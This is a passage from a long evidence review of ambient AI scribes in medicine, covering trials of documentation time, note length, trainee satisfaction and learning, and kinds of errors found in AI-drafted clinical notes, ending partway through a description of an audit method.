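### The randomized trials

Random assignment solves much of this problem, because enthusiasts and sceptics are equally likely to be in any group. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at UCLA Health to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or write notes as usual. The trial lasted two months, from November 2024 to January 2025, and covered about 72,000 visits. The main outcome was the time each physician spent in the note, measured from the logs.

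| AI scribe | Time per note, compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 9.5% less | 17.2% less to 1.8% less |
| DAX Copilot | 1.7% less | 9.4% less to 5.9% more |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group, from 4:30 to 3:49, and by 18 seconds in the control group, from 4:22 to 4:04. The scribe therefore saved about 23 seconds per note. Comparing only Nabla users before and after would have nearly doubled the estimate. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes a day.

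The trial is weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. According to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, notes took 7.8% less time with Nabla than with DAX Copilot, but the 95% interval for that reduction ran from 0.1% to 15.5%. The trial also began two years ago, and both companies may have changed their software since then.

Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits (33.5% for DAX Copilot and 29.5% for Nabla). Lukac and colleagues compared all physicians offered a scribe with all those who weren't, so visits in which physicians had a scribe but didn't use it dilute the effect. If Nabla's average saving of 23 seconds per visit came entirely from the visits in which physicians used it, they saved about 78 seconds in each of those visits (23 / 0.295). They might save less in other visits, because they may have skipped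 the scribe when they expected a poor draft.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool, but at a randomly assigned time (Afshar and Baumann, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 66 practitioners got access to a scribe from the company Abridge in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24-week trial (Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026*, 2026). The team could compare practitioners who had the scribe with those still waiting for it, and each practitioner's later weeks with their earlier ones.

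Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours; 95% interval 10 to 33 minutes). When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 0.5% of observations, the saving was still about 20 minutes, and the interval was narrower.

Heavier use could explain much of the difference between the two trials. The median Wisconsin practitioner used the scribe for 71% of notes. A doctor with 20 visits a day who used it at that rate and saved 78 seconds each time would save about 18 minutes a day, close to the Wisconsin result. This is a rough calculation, and the trials also differed in product and specialty. Nearly half of the Wisconsin practitioners worked in family medicine.

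Both trials recruited clinicians who were willing to try an AI scribe. UCLA found its physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, and Wisconsin required participants to be willing to use the technology. The results therefore apply to clinics that offer a scribe to interested clinicians, and they may not apply to clinics that make everyone use one.

### Larger studies without random assignment

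*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of whom got access to an AI scribe. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among clinicians who got a scribe with the change among those who didn't. For every eight hours of scheduled patients, clinicians with access spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3), a saving of about 10%. If a doctor saw 16 patients in that time, this would be a minute per patient.

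In the raw averages, documentation time fell by about 7 minutes among clinicians who got a scribe and rose by about 7 minutes among those who didn't, so roughly half of the gap comes from the rise in the comparison group. The method assumes that clinicians with a scribe would have had the same rise without it. That may not be true, since they chose to join at four of the five sites, although the two groups' similar trends before adoption offer some support. The raw drop of 7 minutes is probably too low, because the "after" period began when the first clinician at each institution got access, and many others got it later.

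Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, less than the 16.0-minute fall in documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time on other work in the system, such as answering patients' messages or checking notes for accuracy. A pediatric pilot, *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* (2025), found a similar gap. Its 84 clinicians saved 2.8 minutes in notes per appointment, or about 18 minutes a day at their average of 6.3 appointments, but their total time in the record system fell by only 14.8 minutes a day.

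Smaller studies vary a good deal:

- Pearlman and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, compared participants in a three-month pilot with similar clinicians outside it. Participants spent 15.9% less time in notes per appointment, a saving of 1.8 minutes.
- Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes*, found that 45 physicians saved a median of 0.57 minutes (34 seconds) per note over three months, compared with their own earlier figures.
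- *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (2025) describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per visit fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. The difference between the two changes is only 12 seconds.

Ma and colleagues also found that total time in the record system fell by almost 20 minutes a day, although daily documentation time fell by only 7. Faster note-writing can't directly explain the other 13 minutes or so. Something else may have changed during those three months, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell.

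Whether an AI scribe saves time also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* summarizes an emergency department study by Morey and colleagues in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in adult patients' notes when they used an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they had a human scribe. The human scribes did most of the writing and probably most of the correcting, so a hospital that replaces them with software may save money but add to the time its doctors spend on notes.

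The meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) gives a pooled estimate of −0.24 standard deviations for documentation time (95% interval −1.10 to 0.61), which is compatible with anything from a very large saving to a substantial loss. The interval is wide because the studies disagree so much, and the larger trials and cohorts are more informative than the pooled estimate.

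### Time per patient

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) is an observational study from Singapore of nine clinicians in seven specialties who already had experience with their hospital's own AI scribe. Five trained observers timed the whole visit for 169 consultations, 78 with the scribe and 91 without. Four clinicians had their first observed session with the scribe and five without it, so practice should not favor either condition much.

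| Average per patient | Without scribe | With scribe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 0.04 |
| Consultation | 11.5 minutes | 10.9 minutes | 0.42 |
| Total, including preparation and documentation afterwards | 13.7 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 0.57 |

The clinicians saved 48 seconds of documentation per patient but did not see patients significantly faster. They spent 77.1% of the consultation looking at the patient, up from 69.6%. Tan and Heng conclude that the scribe shifts effort toward the patient rather than speeding up the clinic.

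That is plausible, but the study was too small to rule out a shorter visit. Total time varied so much between patients that a simple 95% interval around the half-minute difference would extend about two minutes in each direction. Even if all the time saved on documentation had shortened the visit, a study of this size would probably not have detected the difference.

Rotenstein and colleagues had far more data and found that clinicians with a scribe completed about half a visit more per week, an increase of 1.7%. None of the five institutions required them to book more patients.

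Hospital wards have been studied less than outpatient clinics. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 study of several hospital sites and professions. It concludes that the scribe reduced the documentation burden. The study compares the periods before and after the scribe was introduced, so other changes between them could have contributed. UCLA's control group, for example, became 18 seconds faster without a scribe.

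### Who saves the most time

Rotenstein and colleagues' sample is large enough to compare different kinds of clinician. These are the estimated savings in documentation time per eight scheduled hours:

| Clinicians with access to a scribe | Minutes saved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 26.9 | 22.1 to 31.7 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 9.9 to 15.1 |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 1.2 to 12.8 |
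| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 | 19.6 to 35.6 |
| Attending (fully qualified) physicians | 13.3 | 11.0 to 15.6 |
| Residents | 94.4 | 67.3 to 121.6 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 23.1 to 31.6 |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 9.8 | 7.4 to 12.3 |

Primary care clinicians saved about 15% of their earlier documentation time, compared with 8% in medical specialties and 6% in surgical ones, so the fact that they already wrote more doesn't fully explain their larger savings. Much of a primary care note comes from what the patient says, which a microphone can capture, while a surgeon's note may depend more on what the surgeon sees or feels. Surgeons' notes may also already be short enough that there is less time to save.

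Nurse practitioners and physician assistants seem to save more time than physicians in other places too. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that at this Philadelphia health system, they got back 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians did.

The time saving for residents, doctors still in specialist training, looks very large but comes from only 37 people. Before they had a scribe, they spent 6.2 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, while other residents spent 5.0. Afterwards, both groups spent about 4.9. The scribe may have helped slow writers catch up. But people who sign up during an unusually bad period tend to improve without help, so part of the 94-minute saving may be a return to normal.

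Heavy users saved nearly three times as much time as the rest. Clinicians who find that the scribe saves them time will naturally use it more often, so light users would not necessarily triple their savings by using it more. The heavy users also spent more time on documentation to begin with, 2.85 hours compared with 2.61. In Mass General Brigham's press release *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, Rotenstein emphasized the value of helping clinicians become comfortable enough to use scribes frequently. Training probably helps some people, but measuring how much would require a trial that assigns the training at random.

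### Evening work and later months

Doctors often finish their notes in the evening, and clinics hope that AI scribes will reduce this work. The evidence that they do is weaker than the evidence that they reduce time spent writing notes. In the Wisconsin trial, work outside working hours initially appeared to fall by 30 minutes a day. After Afshar and Baumann removed the highest 3% of observations, many of them apparently artifacts of the conversion to an eight-hour day, the saving shrank to 11 minutes and was no longer significant. Rotenstein and colleagues found a drop of 3.1 minutes, with an interval from 6.8 minutes less to 0.5 minutes more, although some of their alternative analyses showed a significant drop. Pearlman and colleagues found no reduction.

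Other results are more positive. Ma and colleagues measured 5.17 fewer minutes a day, and Jefferson Health reported reductions of up to 16.6%. "Up to" usually marks the best of several results, so the typical reduction there was probably smaller. However, the systematic review *Predictive Analytics and Workflow Automation to Reduce Administrative Burden and Clinician Burnout* (2026) found that evening work increased in some studies.

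Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Providence, a health system based in Washington state, followed more than 1,500 clinicians from July 2023 to March 2025 (Providence, 2026). Time spent on notes fell significantly within the first month, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. Evening documentation did not fall at first but then declined steadily. The researchers' explanation is that clinicians initially checked their drafts for errors after work and later spent less time doing so, according to AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI*.

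If that explanation is right, we can't tell from logged minutes alone why the reviewing declined. Clinicians may have become quicker at spotting errors, or the drafts may have improved. Clinicians may also have come to trust the drafts and checked them less carefully, in which case some of the later time saving reduced safety.

Evening work reversed even more sharply in a Massachusetts program. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that primary care clinicians did 32.1% more evening work ten days after starting, but 41.7% less by day 50. A human scribe finished each AI draft, so the result is weak evidence about the software alone. Only 36% of the clinicians volunteered, and they differed from those who didn't. The program's figures also cover only work after 5:30 p.m., while Rotenstein and colleagues counted any work outside scheduled hours.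 If a doctor saw the last scheduled patient at 4:00 and wrote notes until 5:00, that hour would count only under Rotenstein's definition.

These studies suggest that a scribe's effect in the first two weeks does not reliably predict its effect after two months. There is much less evidence on whether time savings last for years. The UCLA trial ended after two months. Rotenstein and colleagues' data span more than two years, but fewer clinicians contribute to the later months after adoption, and the team considers its estimates most robust for the first five months.

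Afshar and Baumann point out that a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 of a study as in week 2, because the company can update it without notice. They checked the logs every two weeks for sudden changes. Even the most recent data, from Rotenstein and colleagues, end in August 2025, so current scribes may save more time than these studies found, particularly if doctors have less to correct.

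### Longer notes

*AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarizes a quality improvement study that found modestly lower median documentation time and longer notes. This combination makes sense because a model can add a paragraph in a second, and it is quicker for the doctor signing the note to leave in a true but unimportant sentence than to decide whether to delete it.

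Notes written with an AI scribe are sometimes shorter, as they were in the Stanford emergency department. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), a small randomized trial of DAX, frequent users' notes on visits about a specific problem became 35% shorter and took 1.4 minutes less to write. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.38 for both), so the trial is only weak evidence.

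Whether a scribe lengthens notes depends partly on how clinicians wrote them before. Some fill their notes with templates and text copied from earlier visits, and a fresh draft may be shorter. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), a study of 14 emergency departments, found less copied-forward text after the departments introduced a scribe. A doctor who used to write four lines will almost certainly end up with a longer note. Note length also depends on the scribe's template and length settings, which a clinic can change.

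### What a longer note costs its readers

No published study appears to have compared how long clinicians take to read colleagues' AI-drafted notes with how long they take to read ordinary ones. The randomized trials timed only the people who wrote the notes. Total time in the record system includes reading, but it doesn't separate time spent on colleagues' AI-drafted notes from time spent reading everything else.

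Time spent reading longer notes could even make a scribe look better in a study like Rotenstein and colleagues'. If clinicians with a scribe write longer notes, and colleagues in the same department without a scribe have to read them, those colleagues' total time in the record system rises. Because they are the comparison group, this rise would appear in the analysis as a benefit to the clinicians with the scribe. There is no evidence of how large this effect is, and it would mainly change total time rather than documentation time.

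A simple calculation shows how quickly readers could lose what the writer gains:

net saving = *S* − *n* × *w* / *v*

Here *S* is the time the writer saves, *n* is the number of readers, *w* is the number of extra words and *v* is the reading speed. In Tan and Heng's Singapore study, the time saved was 48 seconds. If we assume that the note is 150 words longer and that each reader reads 240 words a minute, or four per second, each reader needs an extra 37.5 seconds. The clinic then still saves about 10 seconds if one person reads the note, but loses 27 if two people do.

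| Extra words | Extra time per reader | Readers needed to cancel a 48-second saving |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 seconds | 4 |
| 150 | 37.5 seconds | 2 |
| 300 | 75 seconds | 1 |

Even at a faster reading speed of six words per second, 150 extra words take 25 seconds, so two readers still use up the time saved. For the invented diabetes patient, the readers could easily include the pharmacist who dispenses the metformin, the nurse who takes blood for the HbA1c, and the doctor at the next visit. If that is the same doctor who signed the note, they will spend part of the time they saved today reading the extra words at next month's appointment.

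The calculation assumes that people read every word, which they often don't. A pharmacist may go straight to the Plan section and never see three added sentences about the patient's sleep. If readers skip two-thirds of the extra text, 150 additional words take each of them only 12.5 seconds. But readers who skip text may miss an important sentence in it.

Some extra words save readers time. A note that gives the reason for the smaller metformin increase takes a few seconds longer to read but could spare the pharmacist a five-minute phone call to the clinic. Notes may also become available sooner. In the 14 emergency departments, clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted to the hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those they sent home. For a ward doctor who would otherwise have had no note, having one probably outweighs the time spent reading an extra paragraph.

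Researchers could measure these benefits and drawbacks with a fairly simple experiment. They could give pharmacists, nurses and doctors either a signed note that began as an AI draft or a note written without AI, then time them as they answer practical questions, such as which dose the patient should take tonight and which test is still outstanding. They could also record wrong answers to see whether faster readers had found the information or missed it.

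## What trainees think of the drafts and what they learn

Trainees often like AI scribes even when the scribes save them no time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes on Trainee Documentation Burden*, Wright, Kanaparthy and colleagues (2025) gave 47 trainee doctors at Yale an AI scribe for two months. The trainees' score on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, fell from 56.3 to 43.3 out of 100. The median time per note rose by 0.4 minutes, which could easily be chance. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which is a benefit in itself. But the team measured workload, usability and time, so we can't tell whether the notes were accurate.

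### How studies measure satisfaction

The simplest way to measure satisfaction is to ask a single question. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, nine of 14 doctors (64%, 95% interval 39% to 84%) were satisfied or very satisfied with their AI scribe. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points on either side would take about 90 respondents.

The way of working people say they prefer depends on the alternatives they are offered. Seven of the same 14 doctors preferred the AI scribe, four preferred a human scribe, three had no preference, and nobody wanted to write notes alone. The eight interns who tried Diabetica could choose only between working with it and working without it.

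Usability scales measure how easy a tool is to learn and use, so a tool that omits allergies from its notes can still score well. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a crossover trial by Webb and colleagues in which 18 emergency physicians used two AI scribes. Both products got similarly high usability scores, but they differed in note quality, with one scoring 39 on a modified PDQI-9 and the other 36.5 (p = 0.011).

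Trainees can exaggerate their opinion of a scribe more easily than their continued use of it. At Yale, 43 of the 47 trainees took up the scribe. But trainees counted as users may use a scribe rarely. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) describes a pilot in which 48 internal medicine residents generated nearly 1,000 notes over six months, or about 21 each, which is less than one a week.

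These measures are weak evidence of accuracy. Most of the studies recruit a few volunteers, who are probably keener on the technology than their colleagues, and question them while the tool is still new. A bigger problem is that users can't see missing facts the way they can see awkward sentences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, found AI notes fluent and clear but weaker on factual accuracy and on capturing new medications.

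People can also be satisfied with a tool they know has faults. The clinicians in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* were generally positive about the quality of the drafts, yet they reported omissions and occasional inaccuracies. This is reasonable if the faults are quick to fix, but it means a high rating does not even show that the user found no errors.

### Surveys of students and residents

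Bindi, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Medical Students' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation (CarePilot)*, had 44 third- and fourth-year students at Texas Christian University each see an actor with a headache. The students documented the visit with CarePilot, which served as both the record system and the tool for generating the note. Immediately afterwards, they answered 27 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages:

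| Item | Average |
|---|---|
| Easy to use | 4.90 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.90 |
| Would use again | 4.90 |
| Better documentation | 4.80 |
| Confidence in accuracy | 4.50 |
| More time with patients | 4.40 |
| Disturbance (a low score is good) | 2.60 |

The study didn't check the notes for accuracy, so we can't tell whether the students' confidence was justified. It also had no visits without CarePilot for comparison, and students who have seen only one actor, playing a patient with a headache, can't know much about whether a tool gives them more time with patients.

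The abstract reports that 13 of the 44 students were neutral or dissatisfied overall. This is odd, because the average could then be at most 4.41, even if everyone else had chosen 5. Students could skip questions, so the 13 may include some who left this one blank.

The answers about disturbance had a standard deviation of 1.77, close to 1.96, the maximum possible for an average of 2.60. Many students must have chosen 1 or 5. Some may have found CarePilot very disruptive, while others may have ticked 5 for every question without noticing that a high score was bad here. The survey took two to five minutes, or four to 11 seconds per question.

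Residents use these tools with real patients, so their opinions should be better informed. In *The Impact of Ambient AI on Resident Documentation and Well-Being*, Anderson and Koran-Scholl (2026) followed 15 third-year family medicine residents in Florida, 13 of whom completed surveys before and after three months with an AI scribe. Their scores improved on the Mini ReZ, a validated questionnaire about well-being and working conditions, and documentation time fell by about three minutes per patient. Total time in the record system dropped from 39 to 29 minutes per patient in the first month, then rose to about 40.

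The study had no control group. The residents used the scribe from April to June of their third year, and family medicine residency in the United States usually ends that June. Residents about to finish training might well feel better about work even without the scribe.

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes: A Pilot Survey of Perspectives*, residents in palliative medicine rated each AI note for accuracy, organization and usefulness, then edited the prompt to improve the next one. The results were mixed and the sample was very small. Still, this method has an advantage over a survey at the end of a pilot, because the residents judged each note while they could still remember the visit.

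### Students who wrote their own note first

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes* is more informative, because the students had something to compare the AI's note with. All 104 first-year students at Yale's medical school wrote a note on a simulated visit without the scribe. Then 47 volunteers received an AI note of the same visit and submitted a new version that drew on both. They also answered a short survey:

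| Statement about the AI note | Students who agreed (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Similar in useful content to my note | 39 |
| More concise than my note | 37 |
| Helpful as a first draft | 31 |
| Left out important details | 26 |
| Regular use may reduce my ability to learn to write a good note | 10 |

These answers overlap a good deal. At least 16 students must have thought that the AI note was more concise than theirs but left out important details. At least ten thought that it left out important details but would still be helpful as a first draft.

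The blinded ratings only partly support the Yale team's conclusion that the students were "discerning" about this trade-off. The clearest change was in the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came. Full marks required the duration of the symptoms, and only eight of the 47 AI notes gave it in that section. After students saw the AI's version, fully acceptable chief complaints fell from 21 to 16, and unacceptable ones rose from three to seven (p = 0.05). Some students evidently replaced a good line of their own with a shorter, worse one. The harm may have been small, since scores for the history of the present illness, where a reader would also look for the duration, didn't fall.

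The average score fell for nine of the ten elements the raters scored, including adverse drug reactions (from 90.8 to 86.5 out of 100). The average across all ten fell from 85.2 to 82.2. Apart from the chief complaint, none of these drops was close to statistically significant, and they all come from the same 47 pairs of notes. But there is no sign that a second look with AI help improved the average note.

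Nine of the 12 students with the lowest scores improved, while eight of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. Weaker writers seemed to benefit, but both groups may simply have moved back toward their usual level. The best students also had almost no room to improve.

### The dispute over learning

Supporters of letting trainees use AI drafts argue that time spent typing is mostly wasted. *Listening in*, a paper about AI recording in orthopedic cancer clinics, presents the argument that residents who finish their notes sooner can ask their supervisors more questions. It adds that residents already use AI and need practice judging its output. In *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026) present both sides of the dispute and suggest that students could compare their own notes with the AI's and discuss the differences with a teacher.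 (Jayaraman works for Suki.) A well-organized draft could also give weaker writers a model to copy.

Opponents argue that trainees learn to reason by composing notes. To write the Assessment for the invented diabetes visit, a student has to decide whether getting up twice a night to urinate is caused by the high glucose or by something else. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* calls this kind of work a "productive struggle". With a draft, the student sees an answer before thinking about the question. Educators call it "never-skilling" when a trainee hands the work over too early and never develops the skill. Such a trainee would also be a poor judge of drafts, because someone who has never decided what belongs in a note may not notice what a draft leaves out.

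Both arguments are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either. Trainees who save time on notes don't necessarily spend it learning, and those in Wright and colleagues' study saved no time per note. The Yale students' results only weakly support the idea that drafts improve less skilled writers.

On the other hand, Raka and colleagues cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better when they produce it themselves than when they only review it. Psychologists have studied this largely with simple material such as word lists, which is very different from diagnosing a patient. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* summarizes a 2026 review in which clinicians reported not recognizing their own notes, or not remembering the patient at the next visit. These reports are closer to actual practice, but they don't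 measure how much clinicians forget.

According to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in their drafts or keep the reasoning skills that writing notes used to build. The Yale study can't answer this either, because its students had done their own thinking before they saw a draft.

Even many cautious educators would let trainees use a scribe eventually, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much unaided writing should come first. Abernethy, Shah and colleagues (2026), who ran the pilot with 48 residents, recommend in *Integrating AI Scribes into Medical Education* that trainees master writing notes before using AI and that a person edit every draft. Rehman (2026) proposes a similar progression, from unaided notes to supervised and then routine use of AI, in *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, a letter replying to the Florida study.

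Many schools would struggle to tell when a student has reached that point. Dabbs, Sairenji and colleagues (2026), in *Student Competency in Outpatient Documentation*, surveyed directors of family medicine clerkships (students' clinical placements) in the United States and Canada. Of the 100 who responded, about a third reported no formal teaching of documentation. Only 19.4% used a common scoring guide, and 37.6% had no formal evaluation of whether students' notes were accurate. So if AI drafts replace students' own writing, some schools will lose practice that nobody was assessing, and they may not notice if students' skills decline.

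### A framework for teaching review

Raka and colleagues' framework, published in October 2026, treats the review of AI drafts as a skill that schools can teach and test. They looked at public information from 25 leading US medical schools in May 2026 and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes. Their framework has four parts:

| Skill | Exercise | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection | Correct a draft with planted errors after a simulated visit | Share of errors found and corrected |
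| Clinical reconciliation | Fix a draft that has the facts right but the priorities wrong, and explain the edits | Rated explanation; agreement with a reference note |
| Independent generation | Write a full note with the AI switched off | Faculty rating over time |
| Trust calibration | Decide whether to use, edit or override drafts of easy and difficult visits | Agreement with experts; confidence compared with errors actually found |

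Students would start learning to find errors before their clinical years, because checking a dose against a conversation takes less experience than judging which problems matter most. For the diabetes visit, a beginner could spot the missing penicillin allergy, but would need more knowledge to see what is wrong with a note that presents the patient's old stomach upset as the main problem and mentions the high glucose last.

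The framework assumes that trainees have already learned to write notes themselves. Raka and colleagues leave it to future studies to define when trainees have reached that point, and they acknowledge that the framework still needs testing. Its most useful idea for satisfaction research is to compare trainees' confidence in their review with the number of errors they caught.

### What a better satisfaction study would record

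Few studies of working clinicians make such comparisons. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, summarizes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published from 2023 to 2026, only four of them randomized trials. Clinicians consistently reported high satisfaction. Few of the studies formally checked accuracy, and those that did found substantial error rates.

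Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, counted which outcomes six prominent evaluations had measured. "Systematically" here means with a validated questionnaire, an objective measure such as log data, or a structured audit:

| Outcome | Measured systematically | Impressions only | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Communication with patients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
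| Content of the note as a narrative | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Equity between patient groups | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ekstrom chose the six evaluations as illustrations and classified them alone, so the exact proportions don't generalize to the whole field. But the pattern matches that in the larger review.

A better study would ask trainees about individual notes on the day they sign them. It would ask separately whether anything was missing and whether anything was false, which the Diabetica questionnaire combined in one item. Blinded raters would then check the same notes against the recordings. Suppose trainees are satisfied with 80 of 100 notes, and raters find an important omission in 20 of those 80 and in 5 of the other 20. The rate is 25% in both groups, so trainees' satisfaction would not help predict which notes had important omissions.

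The study would also repeat its questions after several months, when the novelty has worn off, and include people who have stopped using the scribe. It would record how often each trainee used the scribe and for which patients. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends reporting the change in note length together with clinicians' ratings of conciseness. Comparing the two would show whether trainees had just become used to longer notes.

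Measuring learning requires a comparison group. A residency program could randomly assign new residents to start using an AI scribe immediately or after six months. Everyone would write a few notes without AI at the beginning, at six months and after a year, and blinded raters would score the diagnoses and reasoning as well as the writing. Comparing the groups' scores would show whether early users had fallen behind at six months and whether a delayed start still made a difference after a year.

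## Omissions and errors found in AI drafts

Reported error rates in AI drafts vary widely. In one study, doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of sentences, while in another they found at least one error of any kind in 70% of drafts. Much of this gap comes from different methods of counting, so examples of errors are in some ways more useful than the totals.

### Kinds of error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which they call A, B and C. These are some of the errors they found:

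| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Missing allergy | The doctor asks about allergies and the patient answers | No allergy status, although the note records a prescription |
| Wrong medication | The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps | Nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Wrong dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | "500mg up to four times daily" |
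| Dropped diagnosis | The doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no diagnosis |
| Invented examination | A telephone call | A rash, described under physical examination |
| Planned test recorded as done | An ECG (heart tracing) that reception still has to arrange | ECG performed in clinic today |
| Reversed denial | The patient reports inflamed knees, and the doctor finds swelling and redness | The patient denies swelling and redness |
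| Wrong relative | The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had breast cancer |
| Invented identity | The patient gives the name John Smith | "a 32-year-old woman" |
| Invented date | The pain "started yesterday" | "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026" |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | The doctor suggests a thumb spica (a splint), then chooses a wrist brace instead | "Thumb spica applied" |

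AI scribes can omit allergies or invent them. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested five products on simulated visits. Two of the five drafts left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had mentioned. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but Scribe B recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

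Misheard drug names cause some of the medication errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), a report from a cardiology clinic, describes how the stomach drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient reported no fun. Any doctor would notice these errors, but plausible substitutions are more dangerous. Scribe C, for example, replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine.

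Adding a camera to an AI scribe seems to reduce omissions more than wrong entries. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested a scribe that used images of the patient's medicines as well as audio of the conversation. It made 46 errors in 2,160 entries, 36 of which were wrong entries rather than missing ones. Some may have occurred because products looked alike or differed only slightly in strength, such as 145 mg and 160 mg tablets.

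In the telephone consultation in the table, the doctor said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. Scribe C probably put the patient's account of the rash under a heading meant for examination findings. Anyone who reads the note later will assume that a doctor saw the rash. Fox and colleagues found errors of this kind in ten consultations, all in notes by Scribes B and C.

The splint error in the table is the same kind as the wrong metformin dose in the AI draft of the invented diabetes visit. The doctor suggested a thumb spica splint but then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two products still recorded the splint as applied. Fox and colleagues found this kind of error in only one consultation, so nobody knows how common it is.

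Drafts can also confuse plans with completed actions, or one plan with another. One patient in Fox and colleagues' study had a choice between two antibiotics, and the draft listed both as prescribed. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a draft from a real clinic with an instruction to have blood drawn in one week, when the doctor wanted the test one week before the follow-up visit. Another draft in the same study listed an anxiety medication for the patient that only the patient's spouse took.

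Some errors come from the design of a particular product. All 53 findings that Fox and colleagues classed as dropped diagnoses came from Scribe A, and they occurred in both note formats tested. A customer who knew about this could ask the supplier to change the template.

Other errors depend on what information the scribe has. None of the three products had access to a patient record. When a patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The products also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date by counting back from the day the team ran them. A scribe connected to the record would have the right name and sex, and could reasonably count back from the date of the visit.

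### An audit of 565 drafts

Fox and colleagues took 102 of their consultations from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, the collections of acted British and American visits, and wrote the other 40 themselves. Scribes B and C worked from audio, while Scribe A worked from written transcripts and produced two notes per consultation in different formats, bringing the total to 565 notes. The team collected most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June, so the data are unusually recent for commercial products.

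AI models did almost all of the work of finding errors:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, 11 times looking for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It listed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The team kept the 5,898 that the model had rated as being of high or medium importance.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately checked each of these against the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject a possible error if they could defend doing so.
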